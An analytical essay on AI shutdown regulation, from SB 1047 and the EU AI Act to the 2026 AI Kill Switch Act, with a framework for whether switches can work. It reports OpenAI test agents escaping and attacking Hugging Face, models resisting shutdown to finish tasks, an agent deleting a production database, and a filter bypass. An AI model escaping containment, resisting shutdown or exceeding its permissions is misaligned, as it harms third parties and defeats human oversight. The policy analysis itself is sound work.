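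The third witness, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the techniques behind current AI, thought governments could deal with this by preventing the release of more large models. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, though he didn't explain the figure. He wanted non-profit laboratories to research countermeasures for the remaining risk, and wanted them spread across several allied countries in case one of the governments stopped being democratic.

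All three witnesses supported a duty to report failures. Russell pointed out that a compulsory recall depends on one, because a regulator can't recall a system it doesn't know is dangerous.

Russell's most ambitious suggestion was that computers should run a program only after verifying that it was safe. Computers now run almost any program unless something identifies it as harmful. Like an expiring chip licence, the change would stop a dangerous system by default. But it would require replacing or altering most of the world's computers, and nobody yet knows how to write a proof of safety for a frontier model.

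### A question about recalls in the House of Lords

On November 14, 2023, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked representatives of Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall an unsafe model "like any product recall" (*Large language models*, transcript, 2023). Rob Sherman of Meta began, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used." He then discussed assessing models before release, Meta's guidance to businesses that use them, output filters and licence terms, none of which is a recall.

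Sherman had come closer to an answer earlier in the session, when he explained that Meta's first Llama model had needed a lot of computing power until outside developers adapted it to run on a laptop. "That is not something we did," he said. He rightly presented this as an advantage of open models, but it also means that Meta could not have taken the model back, because it had no control over those laptops.

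PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that the two companies had "dodged the question almost entirely". That is fair to Sherman but not to Owen Larter, Microsoft's witness, because Stowell was short of time and asked him if she could move on unless he had something really different to add, and he agreed.

Another committee member, the Bishop of Leeds, had already asked about the difference between open and closed models. He quoted Ian Hogarth, who had led the British government's AI taskforce, as saying that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Sherman agreed that open models posed additional challenges but wanted to discuss specific risks. He said that superintelligence was by most accounts far away.

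Larter urged caution about publishing the weights of the most capable future models. He wanted governments to license the developers of these models and the operators of the data centres that run them, and to require good security. Better security would help with REACH, since a company can't recall a stolen model any more than a published one. Sherman objected that only large companies could cope with licensing. His concern about competition is reasonable, but it doesn't address how to recall a model.

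*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes procedures for companies, governments and eventually an international system, with regular drills to test whether companies can do what Stowell asked about. For example, all advanced AI services might shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that didn't comply.

A drill would be much better evidence of REACH than a policy director's word. It might also help with WILL, because customers who knew a service would stop twice a year would have a reason to prepare. But a planned five-minute pause wouldn't show how a system would behave if it expected to be shut down permanently.

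### California's "full shutdown"

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, which would have made a shutdown capability compulsory for some AI models. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive adaptations of them. When legislators considered the bill that June, the calculation threshold was roughly ten times the amount used to train any existing model.

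The main dispute about its shutdown rule concerned copies that the developer didn't control. The definition of "full shutdown" went through several versions:

| Version | What had to stop |
|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | The model and all its copies and derivatives, on any computer or storage device that the developer or the operator of a computing cluster held or controlled |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | *Any* of these: training, the model, or derivatives that the developer controlled |
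| Final bill, August 2024 | *All* of these: training, the model where the developer controlled it, and derivatives that the developer controlled |

The first version excluded copies obtained under some standard licences, but the wording was hard to follow. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. It argued that this would discourage them from publishing their models, and that the person who meant to do harm should be liable.

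The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains the amendments that followed. They let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware used to train or run a model, instead of in the model itself, and did not make developers responsible for shutting down derivatives outside their control. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

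The June amendments might have let a developer claim to comply if it could halt training but not the model already in service, because the definition said "any". The final bill changed "any" to "all" and made clear that the duty to shut down the model itself also applied only where the developer controlled it.

This was a sensible retreat, since no company can obey an order to switch off computers it can't reach. But it left out the copies for which REACH is hardest to secure. If people can't take those copies back, they have to decide whether a model is safe before they release it, so the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack. Bengio had proposed much the same to the Senate.

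Critics kept raising the objection after the bill was amended. In August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, criticised the bill in a letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published. She wrote that it would require developers to add kill switches and would lead them to stop releasing open models. The first complaint was partly out of date, because the amended bill would have let a company publish a model without a switch inside it. The second was stronger, because developers would still have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not cause critical harm, and a cautious company might have kept its weights private.

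#### What the duty required

The bill required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model, but didn't define "promptly". It also required a written safety plan describing when the developer would use this capability, and yearly compliance checks by outside auditors from 2026.

The duty would have secured REACH for copies under the developer's control. It would have helped with WILL to a lesser extent, since a company that has published its shutdown conditions can't easily ignore them. But the company would choose the conditions, and it might choose ones it never expected to occur.

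The bill gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown, but California's attorney general could sue and ask a court for an injunction. An earlier draft had listed court-ordered shutdown and deletion of a model's weights among the remedies for harm or an imminent threat, but the final version mentioned only injunctions in general. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but only after someone has prepared a case.

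Companies that operated large computing clusters would have had a separate duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which the customer trained or ran its models. This would have provided a second way to stop a system if its developer couldn't or wouldn't. The penalty for a first violation would have been at most $50,000, which is very little for a company with a cluster of this size. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster could do enough calculations to train a covered model in under 12 days.

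The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident could include the escape of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026 had met that standard, the company would have had to report it more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. The alert probably would not have qualified, because the staff who saw it didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test.

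Another clause required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it, but it applied only before a developer used the model for something other than training or evaluation. OpenAI failed to trace its agents' actions in July 2026, but the agents were taking part in an evaluation, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to be able to recognise what they did. It would still have required OpenAI to be able to stop them, which OpenAI could do.

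#### Who wanted an exemption

Health-care and life-science groups asked legislators to exempt them from the shutdown rule. They argued that their models were essential to medical operations and that a sudden shutdown could harm patients, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. The final bill partly addressed this concern by requiring developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model.

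Their worry was legitimate, and it shows how dependence on AI can weaken a shutdown rule before anyone has used it. A hospital that relies more on a model has a stronger case for an exemption, but a faulty model could also do more harm there. The worry doesn't justify exempting hospitals from having an off switch, because a rule could require both the switch and a way for staff to keep treating patients once the model is off.

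#### The veto and the later law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the size threshold could give the public "a false sense of security", a criticism also often made of the unplug argument. He did not give the shutdown capability as a reason for the veto.

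Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who disclose dangers, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability.

Perez finds that AI laws in other American states likewise require reporting, assessment or disclosure without giving anyone the power to interrupt a running system. These laws help states notice problems and leave the rest to the companies. That choice is defensible, since noticing was what went wrong at OpenAI. But a state that receives an alarming report may have no quick way to act on it.

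### A stop button in Europe and an emergency shutdown in Korea

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates many systems according to what people use them for. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

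The words "safe state" matter because stopping a system may not be enough to prevent harm. A system that controls part of a power grid might do more damage if it stopped halfway through an operation than if it finished. The article also helps overseers notice problems, since they must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and must be aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. The law qualifies these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to argue about how much is necessary.

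Article 14 is poorly suited to the dangers that the unplug argument is meant to answer. It applies to a product in a sensitive use, with a person assigned to watch it. That doesn't describe a frontier model in a laboratory test or an agent that has escaped from one. The article also doesn't mention systems that try to evade their overseers, so it contributes little to NON-INTERFERENCE.

Perez complains that requirements like this one leave the hard questions open, including who may stop the system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Other parts of the Act answer some of them. A business must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. The European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw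 or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers and duties do more for WILL than the stop button does.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization goes further in one respect by providing for an "emergency shutdown" from outside the system. The head of a central government agency can request one to prevent urgent danger to human life or health, and the developer or provider must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. This combines shutdown authority with a trigger, as Russell had wanted, but the trigger is danger to people rather than a particular kind of system behaviour.

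That makes the Korean rule stronger than Article 14 on WILL. It is less useful for a danger that develops without an obvious threat to anyone's life. A model that was quietly copying itself to other companies' servers might not meet the condition until much later. In an emergency, the main dispute could also be over whether the company had a "justifiable reason", since a company in Anthropic's position in June 2026 would surely have argued that it did.

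### Promises, a weakened duty and a code for models

Governments have also relied on promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The companies promised to hold back from building or releasing a model. Some news reports called this a kill switch, which is misleading because the commitment doesn't describe a way to stop a model that is already running. The commitment addresses WILL only weakly, because each company sets its own thresholds and no regulator can enforce them. Still, a company that declines to release a dangerous model doesn't need to recall it, so the promise would be valuable if the companies kept it.

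Montana's legislature weakened a shutdown requirement before passing the Right to Compute Act of 2025. The law mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing power. As introduced, the bill also required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final version instead requires a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as the framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology.

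That framework recommends having a way to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended, so a careful operator may end up with an off switch anyway. But an obligation to consider a recommendation is much weaker than an obligation to have a working switch. The law as passed secures neither REACH nor SUFFICIENCY, whereas the original wording would have secured REACH for the AI in a power station or waterworks and helped with SUFFICIENCY by requiring that people be able to take over.

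Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, is unusual because it addresses the model's behaviour. The code requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The second requirement is well chosen, because many of the models that resisted shutdown in experiments seem to have done so to finish their work.

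This directly addresses NON-INTERFERENCE, which most of the laws hardly mention. But a company can't establish that premise by writing it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and Thornley argues that training may produce a narrower or weaker disposition than the code describes. The code is best understood as a specification that somebody could test models against.

### Who may stop what

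Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. Such instruments include voluntary frameworks and ethical guidelines, which were never meant to bind anyone, so the low number doesn't measure how often legislators tried and failed. More seriously, none of the forty fully explains how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

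Perez blames part of this on the phrase "kill switch", which makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem. An engineer can build the switch, but a law has to settle what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The rules discussed above answer these questions very unevenly:

| Rule | Who may stop the system | What triggers a stop | When it may restart |
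|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | Not specified | Breaking into computers or self-replication | For a recalled system, when the company shows it won't reoffend |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer or cluster operator; a court could order it | Conditions written by the developer | Not specified |
| EU, Article 14 | The person assigned to oversight | Not specified | Not specified |
| Korea | Developer or provider, at an agency's request | Urgent danger to life or health | Not specified |
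| Seoul commitments | Each company, for its own models | Risk above the company's threshold | Implicitly, when the risk is below it |

It is easy to overlook whose evidence can trigger a shutdown. In July 2026, Hugging Face had the best evidence that an attack was under way. Even with a better off switch and knowledge of whose agents were attacking, it would have had to persuade OpenAI or find an official with the power to act.

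The June withdrawal raised the opposite problem, because the government had the power to act but did not disclose its evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But an executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier recognised the risks of frontier models and agents without establishing who could halt a model already in use, and it expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new ones.

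Rules for restarting a system affect whether anyone will agree to stop it. If a company knows in advance what it must show before it can restart a model, stopping is less risky. Without such a rule, the company may fear that a temporary halt will last indefinitely, which gives it a reason to dispute the order or conceal the problem. Clear restart conditions would also give investigators time to find out what went wrong.

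Perez is right that the phrase hides these choices, though it may not be why legislators neglect them. California legislators argued for months about which copies a shutdown should cover, and they used the term "full shutdown". A popular name can also help a proposal get attention, and legislators can still answer all four questions in a bill with "kill switch" in its title.

Older laws show that such rules can be specific. In 1893, Congress required interstate railways to fit trains with continuous brakes so that the driver could control the speed. The law specified both the equipment and its operator. Trains were an easier case because one driver could stop the whole machine. An AI agent may depend on a model from one company, computers from another and passwords from a third, so stopping one part may leave the others running.

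Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. In an emergency, public authorities could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to act. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed for a decision. These measures would strengthen REACH, WILL and NOTICING, but also give attackers more switches to use.

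The other part of the proposal calls for backups that don't depend on AI, for the times when a stop fails. These would also be useful when the switch works. A hospital that can treat patients without its model loses less when somebody turns the model off, and has less reason to ask for an exemption.

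## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which addresses most of the questions Perez thinks lawmakers neglect. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. It defines the events that justify an order, the records a company must keep and how the company can appeal, but it has no rule for when a system may run again.

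### Who would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or operates something that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

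Companies that offer such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The bill does not make clear how the revenue condition applies to new models. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. If "such technology" means one particular system, a company's newest model would usually be exempt until the year after its release. If the phrase means all of the company's large systems together, the leading developers are covered from the start. The broader meaning makes much more sense of the bill. Under either meaning, a young company with a dangerous model and few sales would be exempt. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because California's thresholds applied to the model, regardless of the company's income.

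These numbers could change, because the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account the burden on small businesses, the security risks and how companies release their weights.

### What they would have to be able to do

A company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend access selectively and shut the system down. Selective suspension could apply to an account, a user or a pattern of use, and either the company or the Secretary could identify the target. A company with finer controls than Anthropic had in June would have less reason to hesitate before using them, though the selective suspension clause wouldn't have helped Anthropic sort its users by nationality.

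The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutting it down can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an order has to preserve the weights.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase similar to the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 proposal. Under such a framework, a company might first slow the model's answers, limit who can use it or give it less computing power. It could then disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, as a hospital would need.

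That framework is the most thoughtful part of the bill, but the Secretary only has to consider it, so the rule might leave it out. Official standards for how to shut a system down would be voluntary and due within 180 days. The rule requiring a shutdown capability would be due within 90, so companies might have to build their switches before they saw any guidance.

### When the government could step in

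The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
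- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of lost control include a system subverting its monitoring, gaining access to its own weights or changing its safety restrictions without permission. None of this counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

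The thresholds for an order are very uneven. Ten deaths would justify one, but so might a programming agent editing its own permissions, even if nobody was hurt. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then produced a message saying it should have asked first. If that agent ran on a covered model, the deletion could arguably count as a loss of control. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so one deleted database would be unlikely to lead to a national shutdown. But companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, and a definition this broad could produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are overlooked.

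Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto it. Events would then follow this timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and activity records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied |
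| 48 hours after the order | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |

Homeland Security would have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection, and report to Congress on what it had ordered and why. But it would not have to show the company its evidence. The court would have no deadline, and the order would have no expiry date, which makes the lack of a restart rule more serious.

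Preserving the weights would let the company restart the model if the order turned out to be a mistake. It would also leave a dangerous file that someone could steal, and the bill sets no security standard for storing it.

A company that broke the law would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just qualified, 25 days at the higher maximum could equal a year's revenue from the technology. A company with sales of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and still take in more than it paid until a court intervened. The Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

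A less noticeable clause excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a broken reporting form, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within that time.

### Three cases

The bill's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face and to the problems behind the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits both cases poorly. The analysis below is an interpretation of its wording, which no court has considered and which Homeland Security's rules could change.

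#### The attack on Hugging Face

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, 2026. That was the day of the last recorded action against Hugging Face and a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The drafters therefore can't have written this text with OpenAI's role in mind, which may explain the poor fit.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released the model involved. It also excludes structured testing, and the breach began during a test.

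The third-party condition is probably the smaller obstacle. It appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company because it sells access to other large models, and its duties would then extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity". That could include an unreleased prototype if developing it took enough computing. In any case, PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable pre-release model.

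The exclusion for testing is more serious. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. They could add that if only some structured testing is controlled, a badly controlled test still counts as testing. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific one before it, which would favour the government. But nobody should have to settle this question during an attack.

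Even without the exclusion, it isn't clear that the agents lost control in the sense the bill requires. The definition concerns unintended *goals*. Lieu writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework", so by his account it pursued its assigned goal through unapproved means. The examples in the definition, such as changing safety restrictions, suggest that unapproved means can count too. Still, the drafters seem to have had in mind a machine with its own purpose, while most shutdown resistance in experiments came from models trying to complete a task.

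The same problem could affect other cases. According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a CNBC report that Lieu's office reposted, models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Lieu treats these hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly. A small amendment would help by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment.

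An order would have made little difference to the attack itself. OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't know it needed to, and the bill contains no general duty to monitor. Once OpenAI made the connection on July 20, it would have had until August 4 to file a report, and by then it had found and stopped the last version. The department's audit could have been useful, though, because OpenAI overlooked that version for six days.

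#### The June withdrawal

Anthropic would count as a covered company under the broader reading of the revenue condition, but the Secretary must also determine that a covered incident "has occurred". In June, the government acted on a report that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Nobody had died, and no one has reported that Anthropic's model sabotaged a shutdown or hid anything from its monitors.

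The only category left is a loss of control. The government could argue that a model that answers forbidden questions is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But the bill describes a system that changes its safety restrictions, whereas in June a person got around them. If that person was testing the model, the exclusion for testing might also apply. On the most natural reading, the Secretary could not have ordered the withdrawal.

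The bill's sponsors describe a broader power than it grants. In his article, Lieu describes the Secretary acting against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and compares the bill to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Safety regulators can order a recall because a car's brakes might fail, but the bill allows an emergency order only after a failure has happened. Evidence of a credible risk appears only in the graduated framework, as a reason for a company to use its own controls.

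The gap also makes the bill a weaker replacement for the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June. The bill doesn't repeal those powers, and a future government that feared a model was dangerous but could point to no incident would have good reason to use them again.

#### An open-weight model copied abroad

Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a capable model, thousands of people outside the United States download them, and one of those copies starts attacking American companies.

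Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". He is right about the copies, but the bill doesn't exempt open-weight models. An American cloud company that sold access to one would be operating and offering it, even though somebody else had developed it. If that business was large enough, the Secretary could order the company to stop.

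The attacking copy would keep running. Its owner might keep it private, earn nothing from it and live under a government that would ignore an American order. The bill allows investigations abroad where the law permits, but its emergency orders go only to covered companies. The original developer might be covered if it also sold enough hosted access, but it could shut down only its own service, not the downloaded copies.

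SB 1047's final text limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent limit, so if a company both publishes a model and sells access to it, it may be unclear whether "shut down such technology" includes every copy. A court would probably not require a company to shut down copies it can't control, but adding a similar limit would remove the doubt. The Secretary could also change the definitions to bring more open-weight developers under the law, but those developers would still have no control over the copies.

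### The supporters' case

The sponsors' favourite argument is that being able to stop AI agents lets developers move faster, just as brakes let cars go fast. In the sponsors' announcement, Mark Beall, president of the lobbying group The AI Policy Network, predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and sell them for riskier uses. The argument has some merit, since a bank, for example, has more reason to try an agent it can halt.

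But if off switches are good for business, companies should be building them anyway, as Salesforce has done, so the case for a law has to be that the market won't do enough. Some of the people who need an off switch aren't customers, as Hugging Face discovered, and a company that spends money on a switch it may never use can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. The comparison with car brakes also leaves out a major part of the bill, since drivers control their own brakes, while the Secretary would also be able to use a company's off switch.

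Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, argues more simply that no law guarantees companies can shut down the most powerful models they run. This is true even if Gates is right that people can still stop today's systems. Maintaining the ability to shut a model down from the start is also much easier than adding it later.

Lieu's best argument is about the June order and extends Rozenshtein's complaint, which Small Wars Journal summarised. Lieu writes that the export rules offered no graduated options, "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world", and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. Even people who dislike government orders might prefer one that must be proportionate and reported to Congress, and that can be challenged in a named court. The bill doesn't settle when the government may act before an incident, but it clearly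 improves the rules for what happens afterwards.

Some supporters want the bill mainly as a first step. ControlAI's Connor Leahy welcomed it but added that more work is needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. The bill rests on a weaker claim than the unplug argument, since a person can believe that companies should have an off switch without believing that it would stop a superintelligence.

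### The objections

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a fair description of Congress's various proposals. The Lieu–Moran bill identifies the official and lists the actions, but its criteria for when to act are much less satisfactory, because the definition of lost control is so broad and the exclusion for testing so vague.

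*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the party able to intervene in an AI incident may be a network operator or the owner of a data centre rather than the developer. Officials have to find out where the incident comes from, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it, and know whom to call. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

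Homeland Security could issue an order to a data centre's owner only if the owner was itself a covered company. This limit didn't matter in July because OpenAI could stop its agents itself, but it would have if the agents had taken a copy of the weights.

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that the bill would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem its sponsors worry about. The obvious danger is that attackers could seize the switch. Nvidia raised the same objection to kill switches in chips.

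The objection that attackers could exploit a kill switch applies less strongly to this bill. An official would send an order, and company employees would carry it out with controls that a hosted service needs anyway. The government would not have a button connected to every data centre. An attacker who has taken over the company's controls can already shut the service down. The danger grows if companies add faster, more centralised switches to comply, or if an attacker can forge an order convincing enough to hurry an engineer into obeying it. The bill has no procedure for authenticating orders, so the department would have to create one.

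The article favors testing, security by design and resilience. All three are worth having and compatible with a shutdown capability, but OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them.

Other critics fear overreach. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether a similar Senate bill would make doctors "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". The $500 million threshold exempts an ordinary medical practice, and the duty falls on whoever offers the model, but the practice could still lose its prescription software if that software relied on a model the government shut down. The bill addresses this only by requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and whether to require backups, when writing the rules.

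A less noticed risk of overreach is that the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal against it. A government that disliked a company could use a minor incident as a pretext to act against it. The proportionality requirement would help in court, but the company could lose many customers before the judges ruled. If each order lapsed after, say, two weeks unless a court renewed it, the government could still act quickly and a bad decision would do less damage.

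Finally, the bill does little about a system that resists shutdown, a problem Semafor raised when it reported the proposal. If a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, that counts as a covered incident, and the Secretary can order the company to shut the system down, which the company has just failed to do. The bill does not require the shutdown capability to work against a system that is trying to defeat it, or require anyone to test the capability in a drill.

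The government has few alternatives if the company fails to stop its system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly. They would first have to find its hardware. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If a company refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. The white paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

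The bill could help with NON-INTERFERENCE indirectly, by requiring companies to report resistance while a system is still clumsy enough for people to stop it. But nearly all known examples of resistance come from tests, which the bill excludes. The exclusion makes sense because companies would have a reason to stop looking for alarming test results if every one could bring a shutdown order. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring companies to report serious test results without letting those results trigger an order.

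### Rival proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This avoids the fear of political abuse but leaves the decision with the people who would lose most from a shutdown, so the bill strengthens REACH and does almost nothing for WILL.

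On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Paul blocked it. Paul's objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the idea, but Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Republicans for acting, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, and Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

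Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene much earlier. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The Kill Switch Act would let a company build a system that might someday resist being switched off, as long as the company kept a switch, while Sanders and Casar's approach is that nobody should build such a system.

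The proposed ban on superintelligence follows from the rebuttal of the unplug argument. If people can't rely on switching off a superintelligent machine, they need to stop it before it exists. But regulators would have to recognise dangerous abilities during development, when even developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. If the fear turned out to be exaggerated, the ban would also do far more harm than a kill switch, because it would forbid the benefits along with the dangers. The two bills are compatible, because a government that banned future systems would still want to be able to stop existing ones.

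A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model before it caused any harm, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act, an official could act without a judge, though only after something had gone wrong.

In June, Anthropic's rule would have forced the government to present its evidence to a judge. That would have suited Anthropic very well, which is relevant when judging the rule. The rule still has merit because it lets the government act before a catastrophe. But requiring the danger to be "imminent" creates a problem. The government might suspect for months that a model was dangerous without being able to prove that a catastrophe was close, and by the time it could, the model might be out of reach. A better law might allow a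 short emergency order based on credible evidence of serious risk, with a prompt hearing before a judge.

### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. "This is a common sense idea that should be put into law," he told Bloomberg Government on November 9, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

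When the Associated Press canvassed Congress in September, members of both parties expected no AI bill to move forward, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

If the bill doesn't pass by January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, making him the fourth-ranking member of the incoming majority. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. It would complement the Kill Switch Act, which gives people a way to stop a dangerous system but does little to help them recognise one.

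States may act in the meantime. The Kill Switch Act doesn't stop them from writing their own shutdown rules, and Lieu opposes any federal standard that would prevent them from going further. Feldgoise and colleagues list Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, among the recent proposals. The order is meant to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier.

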